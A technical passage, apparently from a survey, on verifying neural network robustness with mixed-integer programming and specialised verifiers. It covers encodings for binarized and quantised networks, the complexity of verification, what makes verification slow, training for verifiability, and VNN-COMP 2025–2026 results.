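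The other improvement works through the layers from the input and adds constraints that hold throughout the region. It first fixes the neurons whose output cannot change. If the solver still can't settle the property at the root of the search tree, it looks for pairs of neurons in the same layer that cannot both be on. Suppose neuron A is on when at least two of three inputs are on, and neuron B is on when at most one is. A and B can't both be on, but the relaxation allows both to be 0.75. The constraint A + B ≤ 1 removes this error. To test whether such a constraint is valid, the solver maximises A's weighted sum while B is on and checks whether A can still reach its threshold. This small problem involves only one layer and no big-M constraints.

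The table shows the effect on 445 test problems with a one-hour time limit, measured with the l1 norm. Times and node counts are geometric means.

| Formulation | Solved | Time | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single problem for all rivals | 376 | 211.7 s | 9,228 |
| With inequalities for single neurons | 370 | 258.9 s | 9,501 |
| With fixed neurons | 388 | 40.6 s | 78 |
| With fixed neurons and pairs | 431 | 25.5 s | 7 |

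The second row uses a family of inequalities from 2021 that describes each neuron as tightly as possible. The corresponding inequalities for ReLU neurons worked very well in the tests by Anderson and colleagues, but here the 2021 family only added running time. Information about which outputs can occur together in the given region did help.

On the largest network, with four hidden layers and 1,100 neurons, the average radius that the solver could verify rose from 0.64 with nine separate problems to 2.17 with a single problem, and to 3.88 with both improvements. An l1 radius of 3.88 equals the total change from turning about four pixels from black to white. Other verifiers for binarized networks express the problem as a Boolean formula, mostly for the l∞ norm. The integer program is more flexible because changing the norm only requires changing the constraints on the input.

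### Quantised networks

Quantised networks store weights and neuron outputs as short integers, typically of 8 bits, which allow 256 levels. The network multiplies and adds these integers exactly, but rounds each result to the nearest level before passing it on. Its output therefore changes in steps, and a proof about the original network may not hold for the quantised version.

This can happen in the two-neuron network, whose minimum margin is 0.5. Suppose a device stores each neuron's output as a multiple of 0.9. At the input (1, 0.4), the neurons output 1.4 and 0.6, which the device rounds to 1.8 and 0.9. The margin is then 2.5 − 2.7 = −0.2, so this input is a counterexample for the quantised network but not for the original.

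An exact encoding gives each neuron a whole-number variable k for its level. For a step of 0.9 and an unrounded output a, the constraints are

0.9·(k − 0.5) ≤ a ≤ 0.9·(k + 0.5),

and the next layer receives 0.9·k instead of a. (If a lies exactly halfway between two levels, these constraints allow either one, which is sound whatever rounding rule the device uses.) Unlike in an ordinary ReLU network, a neuron that is always on still needs an integer variable, unless its range fits within a single level.

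If the steps are small, treating rounding as a bounded error is often enough. Each of the two neurons is off by at most half a step, so the margin falls by at most one step. Any step below 0.5 therefore preserves the property. With 256 levels between 0 and 2, the step is about 0.008. This method adds no integer variables, but in deep networks the errors accumulate and the bound may become too weak to prove anything.

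### A reformulation for Ising hardware

Ising machines are special-purpose devices, some optical and some quantum, that search for values of binary variables, called "spins", that minimise a quadratic function. They accept no separate constraints. The number of spins is limited, so an encoding has to use as few binary variables as possible.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, number the pieces of each activation function in binary, using one variable per digit instead of the usual one per piece. A staircase function with 256 levels then needs 8 variables instead of 256, so the encoding would suit quantised networks. The numbers of neighbouring pieces differ in one digit, as in 00, 01, 11, 10, which keeps the linking constraints simple.

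On a digit classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, the encoding halved the number of spins. A ReLU has two pieces, so numbering them in binary needs one variable where the baseline needs two. The saving is smaller than it sounds because the ordinary big-M encoding also needs only one variable per ReLU.

The Ising machine selects a piece for every neuron, and a conventional computer checks whether any input in the region fits that choice. If none does, the computer returns a cut that rules out the choice along with others that fail for the same reason. Li and colleagues use Helly's theorem to show that, if the network has few inputs, a contradiction between linear constraints can always be traced to a small number of them, which keeps the cuts short. In their tests, these cuts made the process up to 13 times faster than standard baselines and reduced the number of calls to the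 Ising machine by up to 88%. The guarantee weakens as the number of inputs grows, so it is of little use for an image with 784 pixels. The test results also don't show that an Ising machine can outperform an ordinary MILP solver.

### Linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers

A linear classifier computes each score as a weighted sum of the inputs, so the margin is also linear and its encoding needs no integer variables. For the l∞ norm, the minimum distortion can be computed without an LP solver. If the margin is 1.2 + 2·x1 − x2 and the original input is (0, 0), changing each input by at most ε lowers the margin by at most (2 + 1)·ε, so the minimum distortion is 1.2/3 = 0.4. An LP is useful if the inputs have to satisfy further constraints.

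Encoding a classifier that scores each class by the highest of several linear functions requires binary variables to select that function, as in max-pooling. Kantchelian and colleagues reduced one with thirty linear functions per class to a mixed-integer program and tested it.

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the class of the closest one. With straight-line distance, the inputs that are closer to stored example c than to stored example e satisfy

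|x − c|² ≤ |x − e|².

The |x|² terms on both sides cancel, leaving a linear inequality. The inputs whose nearest example is c therefore form a convex region with flat sides. To find the nearest counterexample, a verifier finds the closest point in the region of each stored example of another class, then keeps the nearest of these points. Finding each point is a small convex problem, an LP for the l1 and l∞ norms and a quadratic program for l2.

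Suppose the stored examples are (0, 0) in class A, and (2, 0) and (0, 3) in class B. For the input (0.2, 0), the region of (2, 0) begins at x1 = 1, which is 0.8 away, and the region of (0, 3) is at least 1.5 away, so the minimum distortion is 0.8.

There is one case for each stored example in another class, so the number of cases grows only linearly. If the classifier takes a vote among the three nearest examples, each case fixes which three are nearest, and a thousand stored examples give about 166 million possible sets of three. A MILP can use binary variables to choose the set, so that branch and bound can discard many sets at once.

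## Judging whether a network is too large

A solver can settle any of the MILPs described so far if it has unlimited time. In practice, it may finish within a second or still be running after a week. The number of neurons is a poor predictor of how long it will take. The number of unstable neurons is a better predictor, though it can also be misleading.

### The worst case

A network with k unstable ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ on/off combinations, so using tighter bounds to prove one of them stable halves the worst case. Zhou and colleagues, who developed Clip-and-Verify, extend this count to activation functions with K linear pieces, which give up to Kᵏ combinations. Proving ten ReLUs stable therefore divides the worst case by 1,024, and proving ten hard tanh neurons stable, which have three pieces each, divides it by 59,049.

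No known method avoids exponential growth on every network, and probably none exists, because deciding whether the region contains a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, in the sense that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

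### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that verification is NP-complete by turning 3-SAT, the logic problem from the previous section, into a question about a ReLU network. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not r" becomes 1 − r. The clause "p or q or not r" becomes

t = 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + 1 − r)).

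If at least one of the three conditions holds, t is 1, because their values add up to at least 1 and the ReLU returns 0. Otherwise, t is 0. The network adds up the t values of all n clauses, and the property to verify is that the total is always below n. A counterexample is then a choice of true and false values that satisfies every clause.

This works only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, but the region also contains everything in between. If every input is 0.5, the three conditions in each clause add up to 1.5, so every formula would appear to have a solution. To exclude such inputs, Katz and colleagues added two ReLUs for each variable x,

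g = ReLU(e − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + e),

with e a very small number, and required g to lie between 0 and e. But g is 0 at x = 0.5, so the condition lets that input through. Requiring g to equal e repairs the proof, because only x = 0 and x = 1 give that value.

Sälzer and Lange (2022) published a corrected proof in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*. They also repaired the part showing that a "yes" answer can be checked quickly. An earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), points out that a counterexample consists of real numbers, and that nothing in the original argument limits how many digits they need. A list of which neurons are on can serve as the short proof instead, since an LP can then quickly find a matching input.

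The finished network has one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so it is hardly larger than the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Restricting a network's shape doesn't make verification much easier in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that it is still NP-complete for deep networks with a single input and only four neurons per layer. Even approximating the minimum output to within a certain constant is NP-hard at that width. Verification takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer, while widths of two and three remain open.

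### What NP-completeness means for one network

If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can decide every property of every network in polynomial time. This limit concerns the hardest networks of each size and does not give the running time for any particular network.

The hard cases exist. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) used an extended form of the 3-SAT construction to build 96 test problems for verifiers, and the annual competition has a similar benchmark. But training does not normally produce networks that encode 3-SAT problems. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. They proved one property for 41 of these networks with about 1.5 million case splits in total, and the verifier timed out on four others.

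The difficult cases are also mostly those where the property is true. A counterexample is short, but a proof that none exists may need the whole search tree, which can be exponentially large. Even a large network is therefore easy to check if it has an easily found counterexample.

### Unstable neurons and solving time

Tjeng and colleagues recorded the number of unstable neurons for five digit classifiers at radius 0.1. Each figure is an average per image.

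| Classifier | ReLUs | Unstable | Rivals ruled out, of 9 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Two layers of 200, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| One layer of 500, certified training | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

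The first two networks have the same design, but the one with 4.5 times as many unstable neurons took almost 40 times as long to verify. The large network has ten times as many ReLUs as the second one but took a third of the time. The slowest network has only 500 neurons, and its average time would be higher without the 20-minute limit.

The large convolutional network and the 500-neuron network have about the same number of unstable neurons, yet their verification times differ by a factor of almost seven. One likely reason is the number of rival classes that the bounds could not rule out in advance. About two rivals remained on average for the convolutional network, but all nine remained for the 500-neuron network, so a proof had to rule out nine possible misclassifications.

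The weights also affect how long verification takes. Many of the 500-neuron network's weights were close to zero. When Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 90% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second's to zero, the average time fell from 312 to 22 seconds.

Xu and colleagues call the number of binary variables the most critical factor in the speed of complete verification, but other factors matter too. The CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs had 1,906 unstable neurons on average, more than any other network in the table, yet verification took only 15 seconds per image. Bounds ruled out about seven of the nine rival classes, and most of the images needed no search because the network misclassified them.

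### Other measures of difficulty

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) proposes five measures that a program can estimate before a long run. If the samples are spread evenly over the square and include its edge, the measures have the following values for the two-neuron network from the first section.

| Measure | Calculation | Two-neuron network |
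|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin | Lowest margin among sampled inputs | 0.5 |
| Interval gap | Distance from the interval bound to that margin, divided by the margin | (0.5 + 1.5)/0.5 = 4 |
| Unstable fraction | Unstable neurons divided by all neurons | 2/2 = 1 |
| Local regions | Logarithm of the number of different gradients | ln 4 ≈ 1.4 |
| Gradient spread | Average of (sum of absolute slopes)² divided by the sum of squared slopes | 1.25 |

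The gradient spread is roughly the number of inputs that affect the margin at a given point. It is 1 where both neurons are on, because only x1 matters there. It is 2 where only one neuron is on, because both inputs matter equally, and 0 where neither is on.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 problems they had built to be robust, plus two older benchmarks. When the gradient spread was small, the unstable fraction had little effect on how often verifiers timed out. In one older benchmark, at most two of the five verifiers could prove any of a group of seven properties, all with a gradient spread above 1,000. In the other, the last 16 problems had interval gaps above 200,000, which suggests that loose bounds were the main obstacle.

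Size matters little for some of the constructed networks, because their first layers map the entire region to a single point. The later layers therefore have constant outputs over the region, however large they are. Four of the five verifiers proved all the problems of this kind in about five seconds each.

### What makes neurons unstable

Changing each input by at most r changes a first-layer neuron's weighted sum by at most r times the sum of its absolute weights. The neuron is unstable if this maximum change is greater than the distance of its original weighted sum from zero.

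In the two-neuron network, the neurons receive 0.7 and 0.3 when the input is (0.5, 0.2). The absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to 2, so within radius r the value it receives can change by up to 2r. Both neurons are stable at radius 0.1, the second is unstable at 0.2, and both are unstable at 0.4. Properties that cover the whole input space, such as global robustness, are the extreme case of a large radius.

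Katz and colleagues measured the effect of the radius on one of their aircraft networks. The table shows two of the five inputs they tested.

| Radius | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Proved, 6 s | Proved, 57 s |
| 0.025 | Proved, 221 s | Proved, 609 s |
| 0.05 | Proved, 1,331 s | Counterexample, 24 s |
| 0.075 | Proved, 4,344 s | Counterexample, 239 s |
| 0.1 | Proved, 14,560 s | Counterexample, 135 s |

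For the first input, the solver took about 2,400 times as long when the radius was ten times as large. For the second, the slowest run was at the largest radius for which the property still held. At larger radii, the solver only had to find one counterexample.

Depth raises the number of neurons that the verifier must treat as unstable, because bounds get looser from layer to layer and it can no longer prove that some stable neurons are stable. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) measured this on digit classifiers. An improved form of interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable neurons by less than 0.4% in the first two layers, but by up to 37% in the third. Plain interval arithmetic overestimated it by 129% in the third layer.

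Ordinary training adds to the problem because it doesn't reward a network for having stable neurons. Adversarial training, which trains a network on the counterexamples an attack finds, doesn't solve the problem either. Xiao and colleagues ran a verifier for up to an hour per image on a small digit classifier trained this way, and the verifier proved robustness for only 19 of 100 images.

### Training for easier verification

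Xiao and colleagues then changed the training step by step, keeping the network design the same and the radius at 0.1. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Training | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| Penalty on large weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| Weights below 0.001 set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s |
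| ReLUs that rarely switch replaced | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| Penalty on unstable neurons | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

The time limit was one hour in the first row and two minutes in the others. Sparse weights made the most difference. They leave fewer terms in each constraint, and by the test above, smaller weights also make it harder for a neuron to change sign. In the fourth row, a ReLU is replaced with a linear function if fewer than 10% of the training images switch it off, or with zero if fewer than 10% switch it on.

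The penalty in the last row is −tanh(1 + l·u), where l and u are the neuron's bounds. If the bounds have opposite signs, l·u is negative and the penalty approaches 1 as the range widens. If they have the same sign, the penalty approaches −1. Training therefore pushes each neuron's range to one side of zero. Compared with training without a penalty, a stronger penalty reduced the number of unstable neurons by 84%, made verification 65 times faster, and lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

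The stability penalty did much more harm on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. It raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09% to 20.27%, but it lowered ordinary accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45% and the share of images that withstood PGD from 31.28% to 26.78%. The network trained with the penalty was probably less robust than the one trained without it, even though the verifier could prove more images robust.

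Certified training lowers a proved bound on the network's error rather than the error that an attack finds, and it also leaves few unstable neurons. In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, one such method had higher ordinary accuracy (54.20%) and certified accuracy (35.20%), though these were measured on 500 images and with a slightly smaller radius.

Later methods face the same trade-off. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) extends several existing training methods with a term that raises the share of stable neurons. This usually reduced verification time but sometimes also reduced accuracy and robustness.

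Removing weights after training also helps only up to a point. When Tjeng and colleagues removed 80% of the first layer's weights from the 500-neuron network, its test error hardly changed and timeouts fell from 16% to 3% of the images. When they removed 90%, timeouts almost disappeared, but the verifier found counterexamples for 17.97% of the images, compared with 14.36% for the original network.

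### The objection that this is a different network

People usually want to verify the network they already have, and a proof about a retrained version doesn't apply to the original. If the retrained network is easy to verify but ten percentage points less accurate, users may reasonably prefer the unverified original.

Xiao and colleagues argue that training and verification should be combined. A developer who needs a guarantee can train for it from the start, and the proof then covers the deployed network. They also suspect that most networks have more parameters than they need, so simplifying them should do little harm.

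This reply is convincing for the digit classifiers, where accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. It is much less convincing for CIFAR-10, where Xiao and colleagues themselves suggest that a robust classifier may need more unstable neurons. It also does not help an outside auditor who has to assess a finished network and cannot retrain it.

### Estimating difficulty before a long run

A few minutes of measurement on a small sample of inputs can show whether a long run is worthwhile:

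1. **Try the cheap methods.** Run an attack, then bound propagation without branching. SuperSimple, an entry in the 2026 competition, does only this. Ladner and colleagues explain that one of its purposes is to show how many problems need nothing more.
2. **Measure what remains.** For each undecided input, record the number of unstable neurons, the number of rivals still possible, and the gap between the lowest margin the attack found and the proved lower bound.
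3. **Increase the radius gradually.** Start with a radius at which the solver finishes within seconds and raise it in steps. If each step multiplies the time by five, a few more steps will put the target out of reach.
4. **Watch the bound during a short search.** Divide the distance from the first bound to zero by the average gain per level of the tree. This gives a rough depth for the finished tree.

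The last step is often the most informative. Suppose the first bound is −3 and must rise to 0. If each level of splits raises it by 0.5, the tree needs about six levels and at most 127 nodes. If each level raises it by only 0.1, the tree needs about 30 levels and up to two billion nodes, which would take eight months at 100 nodes per second. The estimate is crude, because many branches end early and the gains usually vary, but it distinguishes a search that needs another hour from one that would take too long to be practical.

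If most of the sample looks too hard to solve, a smaller radius, tighter bounds or retraining will probably help more than a longer time limit.

### The largest networks so far

Complete proofs now exist for image classifiers with a few million parameters, even when every pixel may change. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports one for the large residual network in the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark, whose networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Verifying such networks is not routine, and the BICCOS tests left some CIFAR-100 properties undecided. Many new methods are still tried first on much smaller problems. For example, *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a new branch-and-bound verifier on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

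The 2026 competition also includes far larger networks, but their parameter counts are a misleading guide to how hard they are to verify. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide up the input region instead of splitting neurons. The largest network is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that its properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values. A proof for one pixel is possible because changing it leaves most neurons stable, but such a proof is little evidence that a verifier could handle changes to every value.

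Memory also limits network size. Verifiers that run on graphics processors normally have to fit the weights and the coefficients of the bounds on one device. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons, whose weights alone take up 4 GB. Computing bounds for 2,048 inputs at once took 27 GB. Dividing the weights between two processors reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. During branch and bound, though, the adjustable slopes that α-CROWN stores for each neuron take up most of the memory, and dividing the weights does not reduce the memory they need.

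### Language models

Complete verification of a large language model is far out of reach. The vision transformers in the competition have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their designers gave them only two or three layers so that verifiers might be able to verify them. The competition's sentence classifier has about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is more than 13,000 times as large as the vision transformers.

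*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that formal methods so far apply only to small networks, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. It also notes a difficulty other than size: no mathematical model adequately describes changes of wording that preserve meaning, so it is unclear what region a verifier should cover.

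Some researchers instead seek a guaranteed limit on how often a model fails, without trying to rule out every failure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for such a limit on unsafe outputs. This can be useful, but it is a weaker guarantee than a MILP proof.

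## Choosing between a MILP solver and a specialised verifier

Specialised verifiers must handle the same on/off choices as a MILP solver, and most also use branch and bound. They differ mainly in what they compute at each node of the search tree, what they store from failed cases, and whether they split on neurons or inputs.

### Verifiers based on logic

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for a solution to a formula that mixes logic with arithmetic. For verification, the formula describes a counterexample, and each ReLU with input z and output y adds the condition that either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0.

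Reluplex, the 2017 verifier by Katz and colleagues, first finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints but may violate some ReLU conditions. It then repairs the violated conditions one at a time, and splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only if the repairs keep failing.

On the two-neuron network, a counterexample must satisfy a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5. The solver might start at the input (0, 0) with a1 = 2 and a2 = 0.5, although both outputs should be 0. Raising the first neuron's input to 2 repairs a1 and moves the network's input to (1, 1). a2 should still be 0 there, but setting it to 0 would violate a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5, because a1 cannot exceed 2. Since no counterexample exists, the solver can never complete all the repairs and eventually has to split.

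In 2019, Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier, MIPVerify, was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex on small digit classifiers. That comparison is out of date because Marabou has since replaced Reluplex and added bound propagation. Marabou was still slower on average than MIPVerify in Xu and colleagues' 2026 tests, but it can produce proofs that another program can check, which the next section covers.

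NeuralSAT uses a different technique, clause learning, which comes from logic solvers. Suppose it proves that no counterexample has neurons 3 and 8 on and neuron 5 off. It records the clause "3 is off, or 8 is off, or 5 is on". If the search later switches on neurons 3 and 8 in another branch, the clause forces neuron 5 on without any new bound calculation. BICCOS stores the same information as a linear cut. The trial splits in the lookahead method of Davis and colleagues can also generate lemmas, extra facts that speed up the search.

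### Why bound propagation suits a graphics processor

A MILP solver normally solves an LP at each node. α,β-CROWN uses bound propagation instead, which reduces each node to a linear formula in the inputs. For the five nodes of the two-neuron search tree, the formulas are:

| Node | Neurons fixed | The margin is at least | Minimum over the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 off | 1.5 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 0.5 |
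| 3 | 1 on | 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 on, 2 off | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 on, 2 on | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 |

Each minimum is the constant minus the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. In this example, the bounds equal those from the five LPs.

A graphics processor is fast when it can apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Here it could process nodes 2 and 3 together, then nodes 4 and 5. In a larger search, one batch can contain thousands of nodes. LP solvers are harder to run this way because the usual algorithm takes a long series of steps, each of which depends on the one before.

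The formulas in the table ignore the limits a split places on the inputs. Suppose a node's formula is 0.5 − x1 − x2 and the node has switched off a neuron whose input is x1 + x2. The formula's minimum over the square is −1.5, but x1 + x2 cannot be positive in this node, so adding β·(x1 + x2) with β = 1 gives a valid lower bound of 0.5. This is the multiplier method the verifier uses for cuts, and the β in the program's name refers to it.

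On larger networks, these bounds are usually weaker than an LP's, because the program adjusts its slopes and multipliers for only a limited number of steps. The search then needs more nodes. But if each node takes a thousandth of the time, the tree can be almost ten levels deeper before the speed advantage disappears, because ten more levels multiply the number of nodes by about a thousand. Zhou and colleagues found that their bound updates on a graphics processor were about 880 times as fast as Gurobi's LPs.

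A MILP solver can be the better choice for a small network. Each LP takes little time, and exact neuron bounds and cuts may leave too few branch-and-bound nodes to make full use of a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN therefore switches to a MILP for smaller networks, with neuron bounds from α-CROWN. In their report on the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues list a Gurobi licence as a requirement for the top two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN needs it only for certain benchmarks, while NeuralSAT uses Gurobi to solve LPs.

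### Splitting the inputs instead of the neurons

A verifier can also divide the input region into smaller boxes. Each neuron's range shrinks with the box, so the relaxation gets tighter. Splitting x1 on the two-neuron network gives these bounds:

| Range of x1 | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −0.5 | Split at 0 |
| −1 to 0 | 1.17 | Discard |
| 0 to 1 | −0.17 | Split at 0.5 |
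| 0 to 0.5 | 0.7 | Discard |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 | Discard |

Splitting inputs takes five nodes here, the same as splitting neurons. The number of neurons matters much less for this method than the number of inputs. Halving every input once produces 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, but 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes for a digit image.

Input splitting works best for networks with up to about ten inputs, which are common as controllers. It suits properties that cover a large region, where most neurons are unstable and splitting on neurons would take too long. It also works with sigmoids and other curved functions, since any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range. It works poorly when the margin is close to zero somewhere in the region, because the boxes there have to become very small.

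A MILP solver branches on integer variables, so it does not normally split the inputs of a ReLU network. The user can divide the input region into boxes beforehand and solve one MILP for each box.

### Clip-and-Verify

An earlier section described Clip-and-Verify as a way to update neuron bounds after a split. It also helps when the verifier splits inputs. For the two-neuron network, the first lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − x1. A counterexample has a margin of zero or less, so it must have x1 ≥ 0.5. The verifier can therefore discard the rest of the square and recompute its bounds for x1 between 0.5 and 1. The new lower bound on the margin is 0.1, as in the last row of the table above, and this proves the property without any split.

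The website Wizwand lists published benchmark results for two relevant sets of problems. *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP* covers the stability of controllers, and *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP* covers networks that perform tasks such as database lookups.

| Method | Parts, lsnc | Time, lsnc | Parts, nn4sys | Time, nn4sys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without clipping | 142.3 million | 115 s | 4.4 million | 1,581 s |
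| Shrinking the box | 92.4 million | 99 s | 2.7 million | 1,194 s |
| Optimising every bound | 5.3 million | 84 s | 2.1 million | 2,846 s |

The more precise version removed 96% of the parts on lsnc, but each part took longer, so the time fell by only 27%. On nn4sys it explored half as many parts but took 80% longer. Clipping changed the speed but not the number of properties verified, which was 40 on lsnc and 194 on nn4sys for all three versions.

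### Semidefinite relaxations

When bound propagation is too loose and branching makes little progress, a semidefinite relaxation may still prove the property. This method is incomplete. It gives tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation but takes much longer to run.

The method adds a new variable for the product of every pair of quantities in the network. A ReLU then needs no binary variable, because y = max(0, z) is equivalent to

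y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y·(y − z) = 0.

The relaxation lets each new variable differ from the product it stands for, and requires only that the table of products be positive semidefinite. This means that the square of any weighted sum of the quantities, when computed from the table, cannot be negative.

On the two-neuron network, this relaxation limits a1 + a2 to 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The margin is therefore at least 0.09, which proves the property without branching. At the relaxed solution, (1, 0), it gives each neuron an output of about 1.21, compared with 1.5 under the triangle relaxation and a true output of 1.

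A doubly non-negative relaxation is tighter still because it also requires the product of any two non-negative quantities to be non-negative. In the example, a1 − z1 and 1 + x2 must both be non-negative, but their product is −0.29 in the semidefinite solution. The extra requirement rules out this solution, so the bound rises above 0.09.

Semidefinite relaxations are difficult to use on large networks. A network with 1,000 neurons has about half a million products, and the semidefinite requirement links all of them. Second-order cone relaxations replace this requirement with many smaller conditions. An earlier section compares one such relaxation with α,β-CROWN. None of the tool descriptions in the 2026 competition mentions semidefinite relaxations.

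### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP is the best available comparison of these programs. Each team chooses one of several cloud machines of equal cost, with or without a graphics processor. The time limits within a benchmark can total at most six hours, which usually leaves a few minutes or less per problem.

The first section described the points for each answer. The rules also give every benchmark equal weight. The best tool on a benchmark gets 100 and the others get a proportional score, so a benchmark of 12 problems counts as much as one of 1,080. The main ranking uses the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. There were 16 of these in 2025 and 24 in 2026.

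Ladner and colleagues report the results of the 2026 competition, which the organisers presented in Lisbon on 24 July. The table compares the main rankings from 2025 and 2026 for the tools that entered in 2025 and for Vibecheck, which was new in 2026. Zonotopes and star sets are geometric shapes that enclose all the values a layer can produce.

| Tool | Main method | 2025, out of 1,600 | 2026, out of 2,400 |
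|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation with branching | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | Combination, including MILP | – | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with branching | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | Clause learning | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | Zonotopes with branching | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| nnenum | Star sets and LPs | 740.3 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | Sampling | 593.3 | 450.8 |

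α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track in 2026, and Vibecheck settled 3,108. Vibecheck's two developers created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, a MILP solver and a branch-and-bound program for graphics processors. α,β-CROWN also came first in the smaller extended track, with the full 600 points.

NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth place partly because of 86 penalties on a benchmark of sentence classifiers. Without those penalties, its total would have been about equal to PyRAT's.

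The number of problems solved shows where the approaches differ. Each cell gives the 2025 figure, then the 2026 figure. The test problems can change between years, so small differences mean little.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Problems | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 186 | 186, 186 | 186, 183 | 185, 186 | 186, 183 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 32 | 32, 32 | 32, 32 | 32, 32 | 18, 14 |
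| Encoded 3-SAT formulas | 2–100 | 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 59, 89 | 44, 31 |
| nn4sys | 1–308 | 194 | 194, 194 | 120, 121 | 40, 163 | 22, 22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 200 | 129, 160 | 112, 137 | 86, 119 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 200 | 175, 177 | 153, 136 | 103, 110 | – |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 200 | 125, 123 | 67, 63 | 83, 70 | – |

The leading tools now perform about equally well on the collision-avoidance networks, which took Reluplex hours or days in 2017. Three of these four tools also solved every problem on the lattice networks, which have only two inputs, but the fourth, nnenum, which divides its sets at each ReLU, had much more trouble. NeuralSAT, which takes a logical approach, did as well as α,β-CROWN on the 3-SAT formulas. α,β-CROWN had its clearest lead over the other tools in the table on large image classifiers.

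PyRAT's gains may come partly from hardware, because the machine it ran on in 2026 had a graphics processor and the one in 2025 did not. The program also changed between the two years.

A few high counts in the full results are doubtful. In 2025, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems and came first on that benchmark. When the organisers repeated the scoring with a small tolerance for rounding in the counterexamples, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV dropped to last. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the next best tool reported 123. The designers of that benchmark had removed most problems with counterexamples, so the scoring is unlikely to catch a false proof.

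The competition also leaves out some of what a user needs to know. Nobody entered a plain MILP verifier in either year, so there is no direct comparison with one. Every question has a yes-or-no answer, so a tool gets no credit for finding an exact minimum margin. Developers choose the settings for their own tools, and someone without their experience may get worse results, particularly with α,β-CROWN, which has many options. NeuralSAT's developers say it works without tuning.

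### A decision guide

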